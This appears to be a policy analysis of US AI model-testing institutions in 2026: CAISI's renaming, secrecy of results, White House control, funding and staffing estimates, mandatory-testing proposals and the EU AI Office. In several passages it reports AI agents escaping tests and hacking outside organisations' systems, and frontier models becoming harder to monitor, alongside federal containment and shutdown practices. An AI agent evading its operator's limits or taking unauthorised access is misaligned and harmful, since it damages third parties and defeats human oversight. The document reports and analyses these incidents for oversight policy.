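Congress was slow to object, and the first complaint came from the President's own party. On 26 June Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the NSA's role and called its expertise world-class, but argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI and the NSA would achieve more by working together. He asked the two men to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

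The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks later, though it may have been coming anyway. In August more members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. By then OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for the people who test their products, but they may prefer a friendly testing body with no regulatory power to a sudden export ban.

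### An accord, a Super Intelligence Force and another new name

AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, which put more pressure on the White House. It responded with another voluntary arrangement, an accord that Trump and six technology companies agreed to on 29 September. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to make sure their tools do not unintentionally hack into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

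Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises. Someone also has to decide whether an auditor is competent and independent of the company that pays it. The centre's staff would be well suited to this, but the terms that Hindustan Times reports do not give them the job.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and others. It reports to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them works for the Commerce Department, although the personnel chief could help an agency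 that struggles to hire.

"Super intelligence" was by then the government's official term for AI. Trump had adopted it in September, and an executive order told agencies to use it in official communications and in documents not set by statute, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new usage more aspirational than accurate.

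CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre still used its old name in the August update on Kimi K3 and was using the new one by 12 October. This renaming matters less than the one in 2025, because it followed from a change of vocabulary across the government, and the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are essentially those Lutnick set out in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

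One of those tasks is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. Unclassified results do not have to be public, but the usual reason for leaving such work unclassified is to let more people use it. Yet the centre has been told to keep most of the results to itself, and that instruction apparently still applies.

### Guidance continued

The centre has continued to publish advice. On 16 October it released ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They include giving an agent no more access than it needs, being able to shut it down quickly and, after an incident, confirming that it is contained before resuming work. The document also tells companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in how a system is set up. According to ExecutiveGov, the document draws on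 the centre's experience of testing frontier models securely.

The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so undermines limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes this from an ordinary security incident, in which the computer system is the target, because here the AI system causes the problem. The definition excludes cases where an attacker hijacks an agent with instructions hidden in an email, since the agent's actions then count as instructed.

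The centre has done more work on losing control of AI than people expected from its 2025 mandate. The Action Plan's request for advice on responding to AI incidents gave it another reason to work on the subject, and the incidents of 2026 made the subject hard to ignore.

A NIST road map from early November proposes updating the agency's main guide to incident response, with one part on security and perhaps another on misuse and malfunction. The road map follows a May workshop with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

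In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the October practices are written mainly for AI developers. He counts about 30 cases that four companies disclosed between July and October, and says that about half affected an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. His company sells security services, so he has an interest here, but his point is fair because a hospital whose network an escaped agent has entered needs different advice from the company that lost control of the agent.

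A company can learn how to contain an agent from the general advice in the practices, but it still needs test results to learn which of this year's models are most likely to need containing.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises the report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

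If so, the White House has been involved since around April, when Burns lost his job and Fall replaced him. That would also explain why Cairncross was able to tell the centre in June to stop publishing, and why Budd sent his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios.

In an Associated Press story of 8 November, two former government officials said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The three transfers may have turned into this looser arrangement, or the two accounts may describe different people.

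Some observers think the change could help. The June order gave the centre's department only a right to be consulted on the government's main testing programme. Direct access to a senior official, which the Institute for Progress wanted, could give the centre's findings more weight. Jade Leung's dual role in Britain is an encouraging precedent. Being closer to the President could also bring more money to the centre, which gets about $10 million a year.

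Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Political staff could also press for findings against a company. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for much of the year, and a finding against an Anthropic model would have been convenient in June. Either kind of pressure would make the results less reliable, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had been applied.

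The British comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the UK government announced Leung's dual role and said whom she would report to. UK AISI also kept publishing detailed results, including some that embarrassed it. In the US, the public learned of the arrangement from unnamed officials, and Cairncross, one of the two men reportedly taking charge, had helped to stop the centre's publications. An informal reporting line also leaves staff with little protection, because they have no settled right to be heard and no document to point to if someone asks them to soften a conclusion.

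The centre would also have access to only part of the White House. Kratsios and Cairncross are not among the named leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which has separate access to the President. Cairncross had also clashed with Bessent, whose department is one of three leaders of the classified testing under the June order. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The centre could lose influence if it were attached to an official who lost such a dispute.

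So far there is more evidence that the arrangement has hurt the centre than that it has helped. The publications have stopped, no permanent director has arrived, and the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November. This may change, since the arrangement was only weeks old and outsiders might not see any increase in influence. The centre could also both gain a hearing for its findings and lose the freedom to publish them. A director with a fixed term, a written reporting line and authority over what the centre publishes would let it keep the access while giving up less independence.

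### What secret results can and cannot do

A secret test can be as useful as a public one to the people who see the results, and secrecy is clearly better than publication when the test finds a flaw that hasn't been repaired. If testers find that a model can break into a common kind of network, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards, the clearinghouse can repair the software before attackers learn of the flaw, and the NSA can decide whether the model should go first to the people defending important systems.

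Hickok points out that secrecy may keep even a developer's own staff from learning the test results if they lack security clearance. Levi and colleagues advise companies to prepare by obtaining clearances. Many of the organisations that most need a warning, such as small hospitals and local utilities, will have few people with clearance.

For everyone else, a secret result has no direct value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test finds a model easy to hijack, and that 2,000 companies would each save $50,000 by choosing a different one. Publishing the result could be worth $100 million to them. If only 50 trusted partners see it, and each saves the same amount, it is worth $2.5 million. But if publishing it also raised the chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point, the expected damage would be $100 million, which would cancel the whole benefit.

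The risk of publishing test results depends on what the testers disclose. A working method of attack is useful to criminals, but a score with a short account of how the testers obtained it is much more useful to buyers than to attackers, who can try the model for themselves. Sanders notes that evaluators routinely keep their test questions secret while publishing methods and results, even for hacking. Britain did much the same in December, when UK AISI published the attack success rates and costs of two OpenAI models. American companies could therefore learn more about these models from the British government than from their own.

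The security argument is stronger for biology, where a small detail could help someone and no software update can fix the weakness. Setting different rules for different risks would be easier to defend than a general pause.

Outside researchers cannot check results that the government keeps secret. Critics found some real faults in CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek, but nobody outside the government can correct a classified benchmark. If someone changed a secret result for political reasons, it would look just like a genuine one.

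Hickok notes that the June order requires no unclassified summary for legislators and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She contrasts this with medicines and cars, for which the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because published AI test results, unlike crash test results, could help someone cause harm. But legislators could read classified results in private, as they do for intelligence programmes, and the public could have a summary.

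Such a summary can be short and need not reveal anything dangerous. The page on GLM-5.2 covers the model's overall ability, its hacking ability and the state of its safeguards in a few bullet points. The centre could write the same for an American model after its release.

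## What an adequate US centre would cost and what Congress has offered

### Money provided and money proposed

Congress gave the American centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Each federal fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for technology projects. It spread the loan over 2025 and 2026, so IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

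The table lists these sums with the main proposals for more.

| Date | Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Appropriations | $10 million a year | Provided |
| Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million in total | Provided |
| April 2026 | President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Congress had not decided by mid-November |
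| 4 June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Split into separate bills |
| 18 June 2026 | H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Cleared committee on 25 June; had not reached the House floor by 17 September |
| 25 June 2026 | Amendment to H.R. 9363 by Representative Jay Obernolte | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

Accounts of the President's request differ by about $1 million. IFP describes an $11 million base plus $16 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million. More importantly, the administration wanted to shrink NIST while expanding the centre, as the same request would cut the agency's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

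Even the $10 million is a maximum. Under the instructions that came with the 2026 money, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on the centre. NIST could spend $5 million on the centre and still comply.

### Where the money and the bill stood in late 2026

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funded military construction until 11 December, largely at the 2026 level. The centre's funding was still $10 million a year in November, so it seems to have been extended in a similar way.

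The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill covering NIST on 12 November. The bill gives NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, which does not mention the centre. The House version gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the President requested.

H.R. 9363 would authorize funding for the centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. PRIA, a service that summarises bills, puts the total authorization at $120 million over six years. If Congress continued to appropriate $10 million a year, the centre would get $60 million over the same period.

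Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" when the House Science Committee considered the bill. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead reports that a House rule blocked larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. The accounts conflict on procedure, but both reasons could have played a part. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but warned against authorizing the centre in a way that would delay the bill.

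The committee approved the bill unanimously. In September, Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This need not hurt the centre, because Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also told the committee that the centre could benefit from more resources. The centre's existence therefore has support in both parties, and the harder questions are how much to spend on it and what to let it do.

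### What a statute would protect

H.R. 9363 would require a Center for AI Security and Innovation with tasks set out in law. A future Commerce Secretary could not then abolish it, or lawfully drop those tasks, by issuing a press release. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for each new administration to set up its own agency for this work. Transformer adds that a more stable centre might attract staff more easily.

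But the protection would expire five years after enactment, when PRIA would end the section establishing the centre. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would end in December 2031, only about two months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

Legal permanence also would not guarantee a budget, a good director or any influence. It is much harder for a law to make officials take test results seriously than to ensure they receive them. The centre's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the June export order took it offline, according to Transformer, yet the results had little effect on what officials did.

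Annual spending laws already offer a different kind of protection. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the 2026 agreement barred agencies from eliminating a programme, or cutting its staff or funding by more than 5%, without Congress's approval. This guards against sudden dismissals better than a list of tasks does, but Congress has to renew it each year, and the words "up to" may weaken it for the centre.

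### How the Institute for Progress reaches $84 million

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the centre, based on the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement. The limited version would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. The full version would cost $84 million and carry out all the tasks.

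The model starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $350,000 per person. It adds 10% for further overheads. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. A staff of 184 produces IFP's figure for the full centre:

- Staff: 184 × $350,000 = $64.4 million
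- With overheads: $64.4 million × 1.10 = $70.8 million
- With contracts and computing: $70.8 million × 1.18 = $83.6 million

Each extra person therefore adds about $454,000 to the annual cost. At that rate the limited centre would have about 57 people. The current $10 million pays for 22, the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would pay for 44, and Obernolte's $100 million would pay for 220.

Developing tests and standards is the most expensive group of tasks, at $24.6 million. Running the tests and monitoring progress in AI costs $13.7 million, sharing the results and working with industry and standards bodies $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. Management, support staff, contracts and computing make up the rest.

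### The weakest assumptions

IFP's estimate uses a single salary for all staff, a simplification that IFP says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The two errors partly cancel out, but a centre that managed to hire many senior people would probably cost more than IFP expects.

The computing share, about $5.7 million a year for the full centre, also looks low. It would pay for many runs of the tests UK AISI published in December, in which a typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, but longer tasks need far more tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre tests 20 models a year on 20 week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each, and that an attempt uses a billion tokens at an average of $2 per million. Each attempt costs $2,000, and the 4,000 attempts cost $8 million. That exceeds the budget even without the cost of trying different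 ways of running the models or renting machines for open-weight ones. Falling prices and free access from developers would help, though relying on free access would make the centre more dependent on those companies.

The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. The alternative figures are also invented.

| Assumption | Annual cost of a centre with 184 staff |
|---|---|
| IFP's model | $84 million |
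| 50 support staff cost $200,000 each | $74 million |
| A quarter of the staff cost $700,000 each | $104 million |
| Computing adds 32% instead of 8% | $101 million |
| Expensive quarter and extra computing together | $126 million |

IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the centre could hire most of its test builders early and later move them to other work. This was a reasonable guess for some kinds of test, but events in 2026 suggest it is wrong for hacking tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models had already beaten it when UK AISI published its first results. A centre that tests hacking ability has to keep building harder tests, so much of the $24.6 million is likely to be a permanent cost.

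Someone who wants a smaller centre could reasonably question the list of tasks. The centre would need fewer people if the NSA did most of the testing for hacking and the national laboratories did most of the testing for weapons. It could also do less to promote American standards abroad. But even the limited version costs more than twice the current appropriation, so it is hard to defend $10 million a year without dropping much of what the administration has asked the centre to do.

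The centre could not spend $84 million well straight away, because it would have to grow several times over. Raising its budget steadily over two or three years would make more sense than one large increase, provided that Congress made the later funding credible enough for people to leave other jobs to work there.

IFP thinks the administration could find some of the money without Congress, since about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible. But that money would come out of NIST's laboratory programmes. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take another $74 million, about 10% of what the House wants to give those programmes after cutting them by 14%. Cutting any programme by more than 5% would also need Congress's approval if the 2027 law repeats the 2026 limits. IFP's other suggestion, the Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses, suits equipment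 better than salaries.

### The comparison with Britain

Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding figure is about right for 2025/26, when the UK institute's £66 million was worth about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, or 5.9 times the American centre's $15 million. Without the loan, the American centre has $10 million, and even the UK institute's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is eight times as much. The extra money in the October Budget will widen the gap.

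According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This suggests that the American centre found fewer weaknesses, although it may have reported some that the companies chose not to publish.

IFP also claims that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does. This seems much too high. The UK government spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year, and the £66 million for testing is about 0.005% of that. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion, would be roughly $350 million. To reach $850 million, the UK's total spending would have to be only about £540 billion, which is close to the day-to-day budgets of its departments. IFP doesn't show its calculation, but it may have left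 pensions, benefits and debt interest out of the UK total while including them in the US total.

The UK's actual spending of $80 million to $90 million is a more useful comparison than a share of the budget. Testing a model costs about as much in Washington as in London, and the US does not need to run four times as many tests just because its government spends four times as much. The UK figure is close to IFP's $84 million, but this is only weak confirmation, because IFP checked its staffing estimates against UK AISI's.

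### Pay and the ways around the limit

A larger budget would let the centre hire more people, but would not by itself raise the salaries it can offer. If a company offers a researcher $800,000 a year and the centre can offer $195,200, the researcher gives up about $605,000 a year by choosing the centre, whether its budget is $10 million or $100 million.

Some people accept this, including Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI. Transformer reports that the centre's staff are widely thought to be among the strongest technical people in Washington. But it would be much harder to find 184 people willing to give up that much.

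The most direct remedy is to let the centre pay higher salaries. IFP says that NIST can already pay some senior scientists more than the usual limit. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft Great American AI Act would let the centre pay "critical technical experts" above the traditional government limits. H.R. 9363 caps how many such experts the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it, as he did with his amendment on funding. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends hiring powers like those the government used to staff its semiconductor programme, which would let the centre hire faster as well as pay more.

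Higher pay probably brings the fewest conflicts of interest, since a well-paid official has less reason to look for another job. Speeding up hiring by removing formal steps makes it easier for politicians to appoint their friends, so the centre's technical staff should have a say in appointments.

Kratsios and OpenAI both favour "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. These experts bring current knowledge that permanent staff may lack. But a tester who expects to return to a company in two years has a reason not to upset it, and will have seen its competitors' unreleased models. Barring testers from working on models from their past and likely future employers would leave a small centre short of staff. If four of its 12 testers came from OpenAI, a third of the team would be unavailable whenever OpenAI submitted a model.

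The centre can borrow staff from other federal agencies without repaying their salaries, or take people on temporary assignment from outside bodies such as universities. But an official on loan from an intelligence agency may put that agency's priorities first, and an academic may depend on research money from an AI company. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 3952, would expand the power to hire technical experts, and sensibly pairs this with a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows. IFP regards borrowed staff as a stopgap that would not be enough even for the limited centre.

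A NIST foundation would create the most obvious conflict of interest. The EPIC Act, a bill IFP supports, would set up the foundation as a non-profit through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. An AI developer could then help fund the centre that tests its models. IFP still wants Congress to fund the centre's core work, which would limit the problem. Congress could limit it further by barring companies that submit models for testing from funding the centre's fellowships, though this would exclude some of the richest likely donors.

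Of these remedies, higher pay for a few dozen permanent experts seems the best place to start. It costs the most per person, but in IFP's model an extra $350,000 for each of 46 people adds only about $21 million a year. Fixed-term experts and borrowed staff could then add to the permanent team instead of replacing it.

### If testing becomes compulsory

All of these estimates assume that companies submit their models voluntarily and that little happens if the centre is slow. OpenAI's blueprint would instead require the most capable models to go through the centre's evaluation before public release, once the centre had enough staff and equipment. The centre would recommend fixes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

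A bill introduced on 10 November has a similar rule, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. The bill would give most of the new work to the NSA, while OpenAI's plan would give it to the centre.

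With a deadline, average capacity is no longer enough. Suppose that companies submit 18 models a year at random times, that each occupies one team of testers for a month, and that the centre has two teams. It could test 24 models a year, so it appears to have capacity to spare. But if a model arrives when both teams are busy, neither can give it a full month before the deadline. On average the submissions would keep 1.5 teams busy, and a standard formula from the study of queues gives the chance that both are occupied when a model arrives:

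(1.5² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² ÷ 2) = 31%.

Five or six of the 18 models would therefore miss a full test. A third team would lower the chance of a miss to 13%, and a fourth to 5%, or about one model a year. If each team has ten people, the two extra teams would cost about $9 million a year at IFP's rates, nearly as much as the centre's whole appropriation. The extension in Gottheimer's bill would be a cheaper way to reduce misses, since testing could wait until a team was free. But companies often release models in response to one another, and a cluster of releases would cause more misses than the formula predicts.

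The rule for missed deadlines also affects who wants the centre to be well funded. If a missed deadline means automatic release, a company loses nothing when the centre is short of staff, and one that expects a bad result may even gain. If it means the company must wait, the industry has a strong reason to lobby for more funding, but an underfunded centre could hold up safe models for months. People who worry about needless restrictions will prefer automatic release and those who worry about catastrophe will prefer the wait, but both should want enough testers that the centre rarely misses a deadline.

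Congress would also have to decide what happens to testing during a government shutdown. Under OpenAI's wording, a shutdown that sent the testers home would presumably count as a constraint on personnel, and developers could release their models untested. A law could prevent this by pausing the testing deadline until the shutdown ends, perhaps with a limit on how long a company has to wait.

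## Two comparison cases: the EU AI Office and the US Office of Technology Assessment

Europe already has a version of the compulsory system that OpenAI and some members of Congress want for the US. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces binding rules on developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate those models and fine their developers. Its record can help show whether legal powers protect and improve a government's expertise better than voluntary agreements do. The comparison is loose, because the office is a regulator with many other duties and had held its full powers for only four months by December.

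The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. It wrote reports and never tested a product, so it offers few lessons about evaluating models. But its history shows how a respected technical body can lose its funding, and how hard it is to bring one back.

### What the EU office can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological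 and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The table sets out the office's main powers over these developers and how it had used them.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Asking for documents and explanations | Requests to many companies in August, and more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
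| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model directly or through outside experts | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Requiring safeguards, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

The AI Office's power to demand access to models is the one that UK AISI and CAISI most obviously lack. A company that refuses to let the office examine its model risks a fine (tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings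 Implementing Act*). The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)).

The law also gives the office's work some protection. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. A commissioner could not remove the office's duties in a speech, the way a British minister removed bias from UK AISI's remit in 2025.

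### The people behind the powers

The AI Office has about 125 staff according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and about 145 according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The unit that supervises the most advanced models, A3, had 36 people in late July according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 according to tportal. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, puts the number working on AI safety at 40. AP describes 38 people as an addition to the office, but they are probably the A3 unit.

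Fewer still could build and run an evaluation, since the unit also needs lawyers and policy officials. The Commission does not name its junior staff, so outsiders cannot count the testers. If half of the 40 were testers, they could form two teams of ten. Working on nothing else, each team could examine one model a month, for a total of about 24 a year.

The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, a period in which it had to prepare for enforcement and help produce a code of practice for developers. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole office, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a longstanding EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a background in telecommunications policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. The unit's lead on AI safety, Simon Möller, came from Google. Another specialist, who had done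 evaluation work for OpenAI, joined in early 2025 but has since left.

Pay is part of the difficulty. Dagens PS reports that the EU's rigid salary scales are slowing recruitment. According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needed to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Secure contracts and direct communication cost less than competitive pay, and may matter nearly as much to someone who wants their findings to have some effect.

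Outside estimates of the staff the office needs are around four times the size of the present unit. Dagens PS puts the need at more than 150 people, and AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 by 2030. Assuming, for illustration, that each extra person costs €200,000 a year, going from 40 to 160 would cost an extra €24 million a year. The Commission could afford this, so hiring people under its own employment rules is probably harder than funding them.

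The office partly makes up for its size by using outsiders. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for particular kinds of risk. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises it on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about AI systems that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

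The law also makes companies pay for some of the testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says developers of very capable models must use external experts to test them. This helps a small office get more testing done efficiently, but its staff still have to judge whether the experts were independent and looked for the right things.

### From information requests to more questions

The office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their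 training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

The safety requests came after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already given the office documents voluntarily, but that it judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had answered the safety requests (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). This is some evidence that the powers helped, but the answers are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much they added.

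On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, how much they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Companies have to report serious incidents, and in July officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the first ones before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But in November, when Virkkunen explained why she needed to question the companies again, she said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre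 incidentes com IA* (2026)).

A legal power to demand information can make a company hand over what it knows, but if the company has not noticed a problem, the regulator needs someone who can find it by examining the model or its records. UK AISI's own security staff discovered its July incident, which no request to a developer could have revealed.

The Commission seems to accept this. In September it said it was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, made the same case in November. Its signatories noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

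### Whether staff or law has been the limit

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models is the best evidence on this. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI had already tested it. The AI Office would not say whether it had access, and of eight national cybersecurity agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with the company (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). Neither Britain nor the EU could compel access at that point, but Britain had a team that Anthropic already knew and had reason to find useful.

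Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May. Months of argument over the terms followed, and the American export order in June complicated matters. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, about five weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). OpenAI gave the agency access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch. The Commission would not say whether political pressure had secured the access to Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

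The new law may have helped, but a European law cannot make an American company break an American export order, and it may not apply to a model that a developer keeps out of the European market. According to Bloomberg's source, UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either. By September, Britain's better relations with the company were no longer enough to secure access, and Europe's formal powers had not visibly produced a better result.

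The law's scope is also in dispute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites the New York Times' account that the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

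The Commission's position seems sensible as policy, since an attack on a European company does the same damage whether the agent came from a product or an experiment. Its legal basis is less secure, because a developer facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to rely on the exemption in court. The exemption looks weakest when the escaped model was already on sale, because the developer then has a continuing duty to assess its risks. More staff could help establish the facts of such a case, but they could not settle what the Act means.

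Politics may matter as much as either. An EU official told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Donald Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July. A larger technical staff would not remove that pressure, but a well-documented finding would be easier to defend against a charge of protectionism.

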